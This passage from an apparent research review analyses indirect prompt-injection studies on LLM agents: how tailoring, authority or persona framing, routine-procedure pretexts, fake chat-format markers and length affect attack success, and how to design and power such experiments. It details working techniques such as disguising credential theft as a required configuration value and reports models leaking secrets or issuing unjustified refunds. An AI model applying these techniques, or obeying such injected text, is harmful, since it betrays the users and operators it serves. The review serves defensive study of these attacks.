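Tailoring the injection to the user's task had a larger proportional effect than the choice of principle. For two tasks, Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to 20% of each injection's text, replacing general phrases with references to what the user wanted. For example, they changed a promise of access to "the content" to one of access to the event details. They tested 35 injections on six models, for a total of 210 trials per version.

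| Task | Untailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a calendar event | 7 of 210 (3.3%) | 39 of 210 (18.6%) |
| Reading restaurant reviews | 14 of 210 (6.7%) | 35 of 210 (16.7%) |

On the calendar task, the ASR rose for every model, from 9% to 43% for DeepSeek-R1 but only from 3% to 6% for GPT-5, which is one extra success. Results on the restaurant task were less consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from no successes to 11 of 35, which accounts for more than half of the total increase. DeepSeek-R1 fell slightly, and GPT-5 did not click in either version.

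This comparison isolates the effect of tailoring fairly well, because the demand, the persuasion principles and most of the text stayed the same. But two tasks are too few to show how much tailoring helps in general, and Korgul and colleagues warn against generalising from them. They describe the two tasks as the most vulnerable in the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the untailored injections' success rates, which were far below the overall average of 25%.

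An attacker can also make the action itself fit the task. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) distinguishes between injections that alter an action the agent must take anyway and those that add a new one. If the user asks the agent to request money from friends for a dinner, an altered action might be requesting a different amount from one friend, and an added action might be sending someone the user's password. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, injections against an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded more often when they altered an action than when they added one. Meta-SecAlign-70B was similarly vulnerable to injections instructing it to give a wrong answer to the user's own question.

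These comparisons change the demand as well as its presentation, so they measure more than persuasiveness. But they suggest why it matters that the demand fits the agent's task. An agent that is already about to send a payment request has less reason to notice a wrong amount than to notice an unrelated email. Placing the injection in text the agent needed for its task gave no consistent advantage over placing it in text the agent came across by chance. Wang and colleagues note that this may be because they allowed fewer kinds of demand in the text the agent needed.

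How an injection is presented can matter as much as what it says. In an email task, Korgul and colleagues tested 35 injections that used a button and 35 matching ones that used a link. GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each clicked the button in 46% of trials and the link in 6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked the button in 66% and the link in 9%. These gaps of at least 40 points are much larger than the 14 points between the best and worst persuasion principles, though the two comparisons used different sets of tasks. If a framing study used buttons in one condition and links in another, researchers could easily mistake this effect for persuasion.

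### One demand in four framings

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) included the plain version of the injection that the web benchmark lacked. It tested a GPT-4o-mini agent on 20 office scenarios, such as looking up meetings or finding a financial report. The injection always appeared in the first tool's output, and the requested action and its target, such as an email to a particular address, stayed the same within each scenario.

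The neutral framing was a plain instruction. The helpful framing presented the demand as a way to give the user a more complete answer. The authority framing imitated urgent system updates and compliance orders. The persona framing described the model as now being in a special operating mode that required the action.

| Framing | Successes | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11–47% |
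| Helpful | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| Authority | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Persona | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% |

All three persuasive framings succeeded more often than the neutral one, but none of the differences Rashidi tested reached the usual 5% significance level. Rashidi compared each framing only with authority, and the closest result to significance was authority against neutral (p = 0.054). With 20 trials per framing, the study was too small to detect moderate differences reliably.

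Rashidi did not test the largest gap, between persona and neutral. Fisher's exact test, which Rashidi used for the other pairs, gives p ≈ 0.004 for 15 successes against 5. Choosing the largest of six possible comparisons after seeing the results makes a small p-value more likely, but multiplying the p-value by six to correct for this still gives about 0.02. This is reasonable evidence that at least one framing raised GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate, but there is no good evidence for ranking the helpful, authority and persona framings against each other.

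The persona framing is also an odd example of persuasion because it gives no reason and makes no appeal. Under Damianakis and Psounis's definitions, it would count as scenario framing. The neutral template was shorter than the helpful and persona templates, so length may also have contributed. A non-persuasive control of the same length, like the one in *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), would help rule that out.

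The results may not carry over to other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested only with the authority framing, and the attack failed in all 20 trials that placed the injection in the first tool's output. In nine of those trials, the model called no tool and so never received the injection. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but didn't take the injected action.

### Conspicuous traps and routine procedures

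An informal benchmark of 30 models, published on a web forum, compared an injection that looked like a trap with one that looked like office routine. Each model had a tool for sending messages and had to summarise a financial report that contained a secret credential. In the trap-like version, the credential was for a service whose name openly referred to data theft, and the text warned against sharing the credential externally. In the routine version, a compliance procedure called for staff to forward such credentials to an auditor. Both versions used the same task, tool, credential format and recipient.

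The conspicuous version drew the credential from 37% of models and the routine version from 73%. Three of the 30 models had no result for the conspicuous version. The other 27 split as follows:

| | Resisted routine version | Failed routine version |
|---|---|---|
| Resisted conspicuous version | 7 | 10 |
| Failed conspicuous version | 1 | 9 |

Only the 11 models whose result changed can show which version was more effective. If the framing made no difference, each of these models would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 is then

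p = 2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹ = 24 / 2,048 ≈ 0.012

The 1 and the 11 are the numbers of ways that none or exactly one of the 11 models could go against the majority, and the factor of 2 is there because the majority could go in either direction. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although models from the same company share much of their training, so they aren't fully independent.

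The test covers many models but only one pair of texts, with no neutral version and one reported outcome for each model and text. The conspicuous text explicitly warned against the leak, so the gap may show that alarming words protect models, rather than that a routine procedure persuades them. The author also develops a guardrail product that checks agents' actions, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models can't protect themselves. The prompts are public, so others can repeat the test.

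GPT-5 sent the credential and explained that the compliance section required it, as if the document had the right to set policy. Claude Opus 4.5 refused, saying, among other things, that the instruction came from the document and that genuine procedures don't email secret keys to outsiders. Those reasons would apply however the attacker worded the demand. A model that had only learned to recognise alarming words would have found none in the routine version.

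*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, August 2026) found an even sharper contrast on older models. The agent held a secret token, read a web page that the attacker controlled, and then chose a single action. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, never leaked the token in the first ten types of attack, each tried 20 times. The researchers then rewrote the attack to present the leak as a routine technical requirement, for example by describing the token as a value that a normal request had to include. Two of these versions succeeded in all 20 trials on GPT-4o. The average success rate across all eight versions, including an unmodified baseline, was 40%.

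In the same experiment, an open social engineering injection that cited an IT audit and urgency failed in every trial on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B obeyed a direct instruction to leak the token 70% of the time, so giving a reason seems to have stopped an attack that usually worked on that model. The experiment tested only one wording of each type of attack, though, so a better-written plea might have worked.

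Agents sometimes cite urgency and appeals to authority as reasons for refusing. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents received an email that used both. Each identified it as social engineering and declined to act, and one listed both features among the warning signs. Neither seriously considered that the email might be genuine, so agents that respond this way could also wrongly flag an urgent request from a real manager.

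A routine technical step avoids these warning signs, and it may also work because the model treats it as part of its task. Rahman and Kim reached this conclusion about GPT-4o after they removed the rule that told it to keep the token confidential and ran both sets of attacks again. The ordinary attacks still never succeeded, and the success rate of the technical versions rose only from 32% to 38%, which is within the normal variation between runs. If the injections had worked by persuading the model to break the rule, removing it should have made a clear difference. Their explanation fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge the source of a text largely by its style.

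### Small changes in wording

Injections with the same framing can have very different success rates. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of each of their two most successful technical versions and ran each paraphrase ten times on GPT-4o. The ASR of the paraphrases ranged from 0% to 100% for one version (mean 52%) and from 0% to 70% for the other (mean 14%).

This is a problem for any study that uses one wording per framing. Rashidi's results span 50 points, but paraphrases of a single framing can differ by twice as much. Running the same text more often gives a better estimate for that text but doesn't show whether the framing or the phrasing made the difference. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs several independently written versions of each framing.

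In a narrower test, Rahman and Kim took one page whose attack had succeeded and changed only the name of the requested token and the short justification for requesting it. The action and its consequences stayed the same. The attack succeeded in 10 of 10 trials when they called the token a signature, 10 of 40 when they used neutral technical labels, and 0 of 20 when they openly called it a credential, the more accurate name.

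People are also poor at predicting an injection's ASR from how plausible it looks to them. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages, each with a different technical excuse. They expected success from the pages where the token was a natural value for the field, but all 13 failed, with no leaks in 130 trials. Some of the same excuses succeeded in up to 60% of trials when the researchers put them into a page that already worked.

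The best wording also differed between closely related models. On GPT-4o, presenting the token as a configuration value worked every time, while presenting it as a login requirement never worked. The login requirement worked 85% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, where the configuration value never worked.

### Newer models and real attackers

Attackers who face a working defence often use persuasion. Damianakis and Psounis found social engineering in 67% of a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to get injections past a defended email assistant, compared with 29% of templates from ordinary benchmarks. Fake structure and disguised text were also more common in the contest templates. But only about 2% of distinct entries in that contest and another one achieved their goal, so the popularity of a technique doesn't show that it works.

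*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a different contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could word their injections as they liked and see most of what the agent had already done. Even so, their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user, which lowers these rates.

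Framing an injected instruction as routine still works on some newer models. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (June 2026) tested a malicious tool whose description presented it as a standard step in the agent's workflow. The attack succeeded in 35% of cases on GPT-5.4, 72% on a Gemini model and 0% on a Claude model. It stole data less often than attacks that replaced a legitimate tool, but it interfered less with the user's task and was therefore harder to notice, which may have been the main benefit of the framing.

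*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (May 2026) suggests that the setting can make a claim of authority more believable. An automated attacker succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.1 in 64% of legal cases but only 18% of financial ones. In the legal cases, the attacker relied mainly on fake confidential memoranda and instructions that seemed to come from a partner in the firm. Lawyers' files normally contain such documents, so the agent may have had less reason to doubt them. But the tasks, tools and demands also differed between the two fields, so the gap isn't a measure of persuasion.

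Some of the most recent models remain vulnerable when the attacker can keep revising the text. On AppWorld, Wang and colleagues measured attack success rates above 20% for GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 after up to 12 rounds of automated rewriting. Rewriting can change the framing, the level of detail and the fit with the task at once, so these figures don't show that the successful injections were more persuasive.

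## Can the effects of length and persuasion be separated?

The paragraph that raised grades in the Wharton study was longer than the one-sentence version, and it also claimed authority and ordered the model not to mention the message. Wanjura and colleagues found that the frontier models remarked on the short injection in 2.3% of trials and on the long one in 0.6%. Long injections might be harder to notice, but the models may instead have obeyed the order not to mention the message.

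When two features always change together, a comparison can't show which one made the difference. This problem is called confounding. Along with length and persuasion, testers often change the demand itself and the format, meaning the layout and labels that suggest who wrote the text. In several experiments, the demand and format mattered more than tone or argument.

### Tone and demand

Dave Fisher nearly published a confounded result. *Role Boundary Plasticity*, his August 2026 forum post, reports about 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. In the basic test, a user asks about the weather, and a tool returns the weather along with an injected instruction to output a code word.

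A calm note asking the model to include the code word somewhere in its answer succeeded in 88.5% of trials, while a forceful order to reply with only the code word succeeded in 38.5%. The difference in tone may explain this gap, if models had learned to recognise aggressive text. But the two injections also made different demands. A model can add a code word and still answer the question about the weather, whereas replying with only the code word means abandoning the user's task. Fisher therefore wrote a third version, which asked for only the code word but in the calm tone.

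| Tone | Demand | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Add to the answer | 85 of 96 | 88.5% |
| Calm | Replace the answer | 33 of 96 | 34.4% |
| Forceful | Replace the answer | 37 of 96 | 38.5% |

In a calm tone, switching the demand between adding a code word and replacing the answer with it changed the ASR by 54 points. Changing the tone of the replacement demand changed the ASR by 4 points, and the forceful version succeeded slightly more often. Gemma 4 31B added the code word in all six trials but never replaced its answer with it, in either tone. Fisher concludes that models weigh how much compliance would interfere with the user's task. If so, real attacks are harder to defend against, because attackers usually want an extra action and have no reason to stop the agent from finishing its work.

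The evidence about demand is stronger than the evidence about tone. If the trials were independent, the 4-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±14 points, so a moderate effect of tone in either direction is still possible. Fisher also didn't test the fourth combination, a forceful request to add the code word, so we can't tell whether tone matters more when the demand is easy to satisfy.

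### The refund test

Outputting a code word is harmless, so Fisher also tested a harmful action. The model worked as a support agent with a tool for issuing refunds, and its instructions allowed a refund only when the customer's ticket justified one. An injection in the ticket told it to refund $500. Fisher counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the tool with that amount, which happened in 34 of 144 trials.

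The success rate depended heavily on the wording, even though the requested action stayed the same. A polite aside succeeded in 1 of 48 trials (2%), a calm note in the style of a system message in 24 of 48 (50%), and a forceful override in 9 of 48 (19%).

Fisher doesn't credit the calm tone for the difference, because the forceful version also openly told the agent to ignore the refund policy and not to ask for confirmation. The agents may have reacted to this explicit request to break policy rather than to the forceful tone. Testing a forceful order that didn't mention the policy would have helped settle the question. The gap between the polite aside and the calm note is even larger, even though neither was aggressive. One plausible reason is that the note appeared to come from the system, but the test didn't isolate this feature either.

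Fisher ran the project alone in three days, with only six trials per model for each version of the code-word test and three for each version of the refund test. The pooled results are informative, but the results for single models are weak evidence. Fisher names only open-weight models in the refund results, such as gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the leading closed models might respond differently.

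Fisher also found four scoring and design errors that each affected an important figure. One scorer counted the code word wherever it appeared, so a model that mentioned it while refusing could be scored as having obeyed. Because Fisher had saved every raw response, Fisher could correct the errors by rescoring the responses without rerunning the trials.

Another problem, which rescoring can't fix, is that an odd code word makes it obvious that someone is running an experiment. Qwen 3.5 identified the injection as an attack in 62 of 86 trials but obeyed it in 39 of those 62, and in its reasoning it treated outputting the code word as the way to pass the test. The refund test is more convincing in this respect because its injection has a goal that a real attacker might have.

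### Text that resembles the user's

Fisher was responding to *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection*, a forum post in which Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui present the role-confusion theory, which holds that models infer who wrote a passage largely from how it sounds. The theory offers another explanation for many results that look like persuasion. A friendly request that gives a reason may succeed because it reads like a message from the user, rather than because the reason is convincing.

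To test this on agents, Ye and colleagues put the same command inside 212 different templates. Some templates stated that the text came from the user, while others imitated the headings of a chat. This is the experiment in which the ASR rose from 2% to 70% as the model's internal activations for the command more closely resembled those for user text. Because the command stayed the same, its content can't explain the rise. Templates that named the user as the source made up only 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by resemblance to user text.

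Another of their experiments tested the quality of an argument separately from its style and found that style mattered much more. The researchers took harmful chat requests, added fake reasoning written to sound like the model's own thoughts, and tested them on six OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Requests with plausible reasoning succeeded 63% of the time, and those with absurd reasoning 60%. When another model rewrote the reasoning in ordinary language but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

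These requests arrived as user messages, not in tool results. Fake reasoning also worked in a web page that an agent read, raising the attack success rate to 56–70% on every model tested. But Ye and colleagues compared good and bad arguments only in the chat setting, so it's less certain that the quality of an injection's reasons would matter as little with an agent.

Showing that role confusion causes the attacks to succeed is also harder than showing that it predicts their success. Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, repeated parts of the work on gpt-oss-20b and found the same pattern. Mogford then changed the model's internal activations without changing the text. Small changes along the direction that the classifier measures barely affected the ASR. Larger changes lowered it, but random changes of the same size lowered it just as much. The classifier might therefore measure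 something that accompanies successful attacks but doesn't cause them.

One of the paper's authors replied to Mogford that the fixed-command experiment is the cleaner evidence, because rewriting a passage to remove its style changes many things at once. Any hidden third factor in that experiment would have to respond to both real role labels and fake claims about the source, and also influence obedience. The author argues that such a factor would simply be role perception. In later experiments on the same small model, shifting a command's activations toward those of user text raised the ASR, which also favours the causal explanation.

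The apparent source of a text can affect whether a model obeys it, even when the wording doesn't change. In Fisher's tests, when an injection in a tool result contained fake markers suggesting that the tool's output had ended and a user's message had begun, Claude Opus 5 obeyed in 33% to 83% of trials for the two formats that Fisher describes. It never obeyed plain injections, including one with the same calm wording but no markers. Each figure comes from about six trials, but the difference is a good reason to keep the format fixed in any test of persuasion.

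### Format compared with dialogue

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) varied format and persuasion in the same experiment. The basic version was a command preceded by an order to ignore earlier instructions. For the persuasive version, GPT-4.1 wrote a fake seven-turn conversation in which a user explains why the action is necessary, breaks it into harmless-looking steps, and gets the assistant's agreement. *ChatInject* tested both versions as plain text and in a format that imitated the one a model uses to separate messages from different sources.

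They ran all four combinations on six models, most of them from 2025: Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Grok-2. The average ASRs on two benchmarks were:

| | *INJECAGENT* | *AgentDojo* |
|---|---|---|
| Bare command, plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Dialogue, plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Bare command, chat format | 45.9% | 32.1% |
| Dialogue, chat format | 52.3% | 39.0% |

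On these models, imitating the chat format raised the average attack success rate by 19 to 45 points, depending on the benchmark and the content. Adding the dialogue had a smaller and less consistent effect, ranging from a 7-point drop to a 15-point rise.

Chang and colleagues describe a strong synergy between format and dialogue, but only the *INJECAGENT* averages support this. In those averages, the dialogue lowered the ASR in plain text and raised it in chat format. On *AgentDojo*, the dialogue added 15 points in plain text and only 7 in chat format, so the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. An experiment can detect an interaction only by testing all the combinations.

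Comparing the bare command with the dialogue still mixes several differences. The dialogue is much longer and makes a gentler demand. It asks the agent to finish the user's task and then do something extra, whereas the bare command begins by telling the agent to disregard everything else. Fisher's results suggest that this difference in demand alone could have a large effect.

Chang and colleagues also varied the number of turns in the fake conversation from 2 to 14. The ASR stayed about the same, although the agents completed fewer of the users' own tasks as the conversation grew. The extra turns added both length and persuasion, so neither seems to have helped the attacker much after the first few turns. The kind of persuasion made more difference, with time pressure and social punishment generally working better than negotiation.

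### Neutral text of the same length

A long persuasive injection needs a long unpersuasive one for comparison. *Persuasion Propagation* (Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues, February 2026) shows how to build such a control. The study tested whether persuading an agent about one topic affects its work on an unrelated one. Before a coding or web research task, the agent received either no extra text, a neutral passage, or an argument against its stated opinion on a subject such as online privacy. The neutral passage and the argument were of similar length, appeared in the same place, and led to the same follow-up questions.

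The argument contained no instruction about the later task, so this wasn't an injection test and it has no ASR. The outcome was how the agent worked. These are the averages for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025:

| | No extra text | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Time on coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

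Persuasive text made the web research 56% longer than neutral text did, but only 15% longer than no text. In coding, agents that had read persuasive text took half as long as those that had read neutral text, but slightly longer than those that had read nothing. Individual runs varied a great deal, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that neutral text alone changed the agents' behaviour.

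Jeong and colleagues use neutral text to remove the effect of having some earlier conversation, whatever its content, and they keep a condition with no text to show how large that effect is. A test of injections also needs both comparisons. If padding makes the agent less likely to obey, a tester who has only the padded control might attribute to persuasion a difference that the padding caused.

Studies outside prompt injection disagree about how much length matters by itself. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested whether misleading text could make models answer questions about images incorrectly. On GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, a single persuasive paragraph lowered accuracy much more than neutral paragraphs of matched length, which left it close to 100%.

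*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), by contrast, suggests that much of the apparent benefit of good reasoning came from length and repetition. One model tried to persuade another with a message that included its reasoning, and it succeeded 65.8% of the time. The rate was still 62.3% when meaningless padding of exactly the same length replaced the reasoning, and it rose to 70.9% when the replacement was the conclusion repeated over and over. A long injection that restates its demand several times might work for the same reason, so experiments need a separate control for repetition.

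### Is length part of persuasion?

Some researchers object to removing the effect of length. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) compared explanations meant to steer participants toward more sustainable products. The persuasive explanations were longer because they described a benefit or mentioned what other people choose. The researchers argue that length is therefore part of the treatment, and that adjusting for it would remove some of the effect they wanted to measure. Instead, they reported a separate check, which found that the difference in length did not significantly predict what participants chose.

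This is a good argument against writing persuasive texts of varying length and correcting for length afterwards, but a weaker one against setting length and framing independently before the experiment. If the tester sets both a neutral and a persuasive injection at 160 words, length no longer depends on persuasiveness.

The two approaches also serve different purposes. Attackers can make an injection as long as its pretext requires, so comparing natural short injections with natural long ones gives a fair estimate of the threat. Developers trying to improve a guardrail need to know why the long ones work, which requires varying length and persuasion separately. If padding alone defeats a filter, they might have it check smaller pieces of text, but this wouldn't protect a model that acts on false claims of authority. A thorough test can include both kinds of comparison.

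### A crossed design

A crossed design tests every length with every framing. The smallest useful version has four cells, shown here with 20 and 160 words as example lengths:

| | Neutral framing | Persuasive framing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | Demand with a few neutral words | Demand with a brief reason |
| 160 words | Demand with neutral padding | Demand with a fully developed reason |

Comparing the two columns within a row shows the effect of framing at a fixed length, and comparing the two rows of the neutral column shows the effect of length without persuasion. The rows of the persuasive column are harder to interpret because a longer excuse usually contains more reasons. A tester can add a cell that pads the 20-word persuasive injection to 160 words with neutral text. If the padded version succeeds about as often as the short one, but the excuse with more reasons succeeds more often,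 the added reasons probably matter more than the added words.

The experiment should also keep the bare demand with no padding, for the reason *Persuasion Propagation* illustrates. A third length, such as 60 words, would show whether the ASR rises steadily with length, and a long version that only repeats the demand would test the effect of repetition.

The neutral padding needs as much care as the persuasive text. It should give no reason to comply, claim no authority and set no deadline. It should also match the style of the persuasive version, since text that sounds more like a user could raise the ASR without making any argument. A tester who can inspect the model's internal activations could check this with classifiers like those of Ye and colleagues. Using several different padding texts makes it less likely that an unnoticed effect of one of them will skew the results.

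The lengths don't have to match perfectly. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of which political requests models refuse, compared 108 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same number of words and differed on average by about half a character. This tiny gap was statistically significant (p < 0.001) because it was so consistent. The researchers therefore judged the match by the standardised difference, the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the values, which was very small at 0.078. With only a few pairs, a significance test can also miss a large mismatch.

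Three other features must stay the same in every cell:

- **The demand.** The requested action and its target should be identical, and so should what the injection says about the user's task. An injection that asks for something extra isn't comparable with one that asks the agent to drop its task.
- **The format.** The apparent sender, labels and layout should not change, and neither should the choice between a link and a button.
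- **The position.** The injection should appear in the same tool result and at the same place in the host text.

In Rashidi's tests on GPT-4o-mini, the same authority injection succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when it was in the first tool's output and in 4 of 20 when it was in the second's. Most of the drop occurred because the agent finished before calling the second tool in 13 of the 20 trials, not because it resisted the injection. In trials where the agent encountered the injection, the success counts were 12 of 18 for the first tool and 4 of 7 for the second. A study that put short injections in the first tool's output and long ones in the second's could easily mistake this effect of position for an effect of length.

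Each framing also needs several independently written versions, because the ASRs of Rahman and Kim's paraphrases varied widely. Ideally, different people would write them without knowing which versions had already worked.

### A model for the results

Once the trials are complete, a logistic regression can estimate the effects together. It models the probability p that an attack succeeds:

logit(p) = a + b₁ log(length) + b₂ framing + b₃ [log(length) × framing] + scenario effect

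The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. An ASR of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. Using log-odds keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1, however large the effects are.

Length is measured relative to the shortest version, so 20 words counts as 1 and 160 words as 8. This makes the other terms easier to interpret, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Framing is 0 for neutral and 1 for persuasive.

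The term a sets the odds for a 20-word neutral injection in a typical scenario. The coefficient b₁ is the effect of length for neutral injections. Because the model uses the logarithm of length, going from 20 to 40 words multiplies the odds by the same factor as going from 80 to 160. The coefficient b₂ is the effect of persuasive framing at 20 words, and b₃ is how much that effect changes as the text gets longer. If b₃ is zero, persuasion multiplies the odds by the same factor at every length. If b₃ is positive, persuasion helps the attacker more in longer injections.

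Here is an invented example. Suppose that a 20-word neutral injection succeeds 25% of the time and a 20-word persuasive one 60%. The odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, a factor of 4.5, so b₂ is log(4.5), or about 1.5. Suppose also that b₁ is 0.3. The model then predicts:

| | Neutral | Persuasive, b₃ = 0 | Persuasive, b₃ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 25% | 60% | 60% |
| 160 words | 38% | 74% | 84% |

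Length and persuasion both matter when b₃ is zero, but they don't reinforce each other. If b₃ is 0.3, a long, persuasive injection does better than the separate effects of length and persuasion would predict.

The scenario effect accounts for some situations being easier to attack than others. In Rashidi's study, the authority framing never succeeded in 5 of the 20 scenarios, wherever the injection appeared. Without this term, the analysis would treat repeated trials of one scenario as unrelated. The effect of framing may also differ between scenarios. When the attacker wanted calendar data, authority framing succeeded in 3 of 4 cases and neutral wording in 0 of 4, but both succeeded in 2 of 4 when the attacker wanted something deleted. With enough scenarios, the regression can let b₂ vary between them. It can also include a similar effect for each written version of an injection.

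The regression assumes that the odds move steadily in one direction with length, but the filler experiments by Lee and colleagues found rises followed by falls. With three or more lengths, a tester can give each its own coefficient and check whether a straight line fits. Testers also need to convert the coefficients back into percentages before judging risk, because multiplying the odds by 4.5 raises an ASR of 25% to 60%, but an ASR of 1% to only about 4%. If a model never obeys the injected instructions in any cell, the regression can't estimate the effects.

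### How many trials are enough?

Rashidi calculated how many trials would have been enough to detect the gap between authority framing (60%) and neutral framing (25%), using a standard formula for the number needed in each condition:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two ASRs. The value z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it really exists. For 60% and 25%:

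n = 2.80² × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.35² ≈ 27.4

That rounds up to 28 trials per condition, or 112 for four framings. With 20 trials per condition, the power was about 67%.

Twenty-eight is the minimum under favourable assumptions. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter, requires about 36. Correcting for comparisons among all six pairs of framings raises the formula's result from 28 to 43.

The assumed gap matters more than either of these adjustments. Rashidi's 35-point difference is itself uncertain, with a margin of error of about ±29 points, so the true gap could be much smaller. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials:

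| ASRs to tell apart | Gap | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 25% | 35 points | 28 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 95 |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 385 |
| 4% and 2% | 2 points | 1,139 |

The last row is the most relevant to current frontier models, which often follow fewer than 5% of injections. At such low rates, a few dozen trials per condition can't show that a guardrail works equally well against short and long injections. Observing 0 successes in 30 trials at each length would be compatible with the ASR doubling from 2% to 4% between them.

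Detecting an interaction takes even more trials, because the tester must compare two gaps, each with its own uncertainty. When ASRs are near 50%, detecting that persuasion raises the ASR by 10 points more in long injections than in short ones takes about 785 trials in each of the four cells, or 3,140 in total. A small study can therefore detect a large effect of persuasive framing but provide almost no evidence about whether length strengthens it.

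The formula also assumes independent trials, and running one scenario 28 times doesn't provide 28 independent tests. At the lowest randomness setting, which Rashidi used, a model gives nearly the same response every time, so repeats add little. Running every scenario in every cell helps, because a scenario that is easy to attack then affects every cell. But if framing works in some scenarios and not in others, only more scenarios will give a better estimate of its average effect. For a design with several scenarios and wordings, the tester can simulate results with assumed effects, analyse them with the planned regression, and add scenarios until the regression detects the effects often enough.

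## Do added warnings and filters make resistance more consistent?

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add guardrails: a written warning in the prompt, a guard model that screens what the agent reads, or limits on what the agent may do. Any of these can lower the average attack success rate without making resistance more consistent. Suppose a blunt injection succeeds 10% of the time and a plausible one 50%. A filter that stops every blunt injection and no plausible ones lowers the average from 30% to 25%. An attacker who uses the plausible wording still succeeds half the time, and the gap between the two wordings grows from 40 to 50 percentage points.

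In tests, small filters often behave this way. Written warnings range from useless to very effective, depending on the model. Large language models make much better filters than small classifiers. Limits on the agent's actions don't depend on the injection's wording, but they can't protect the actions the user's task requires.

### A warning tested at six attack levels

A written warning helps only if the model recognises the injection as something the warning covers. Persuasive wording could prevent this by making the injection read like part of the task. Length could also matter, since a warning at the start of the prompt may be thousands of tokens away from an injection in a long document.

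Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested a warning on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The model had to summarise a text containing an injected instruction to make a harmless tool call. An attack succeeded if the model produced that call with the attacker's text in it. The researchers tried six attack levels, with 24 samples per level in each condition:

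| Attack level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 20 of 144 |
| Warning | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 18 of 144 |

Attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time without the warning and 12.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86). The margin of error on that difference is about ±8 percentage points, so a modest benefit is still possible. Four of the six levels had almost no successful attacks for the warning to prevent, so nearly all the evidence comes from levels 1 and 2.

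The researchers had expected obedience to rise with each level, but it clearly did not. The levels were different kinds of attack rather than increasing strengths of one attack. The level 2 attack presented the demand as something the document's owner required, and it succeeded half the time. The level 3 attack was worded as an urgent system notice that told the model not to mention it, and it succeeded once. The low counts at levels 4 and 5 may not reflect resistance, because only 58% of outputs at level 4 and 50% at level 5 contained a readable tool call.

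Results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about larger ones. In a second experiment, Aljumaily and colleagues ran the same model and its 7-billion-parameter version as agents on 13 tasks, with 156 attacks per model and defence. The warning lowered obedience from 67% to 65% on the smaller model and from 86% to 55% on the larger one. The smaller model completed only half of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to apply the warning. Even the 7B model is very small by current standards.

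On the 7B model, the warning helped less against the strongest type of attack than it did on average. It cut that type's success rate in single attempts from 100% to 77%, a fall of 23 percentage points, compared with 31 for all attacks together. The 95% interval for the 77% figure runs from 54% to 96%, so the difference is only suggestive.

The researchers then combined the warning with marks throughout the untrusted text. The 7B model's average obedience to injected instructions fell to 42%. The attack type that did best over repeated attempts succeeded 44% of the time in a single attempt, which is close to the average, so resistance was probably more even as well as stronger.

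### Reminders at every step

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit with *INFUSE*, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software, and 56 attacks, such as stealing access keys or weakening file permissions. They recorded 41,824 attack runs on 19 models. Without defences, the average ASR was 19.6%.

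The comparison of defences used five models, 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. This selection raised the starting attack success rate (ASR) to 58.2%.

| Defence | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
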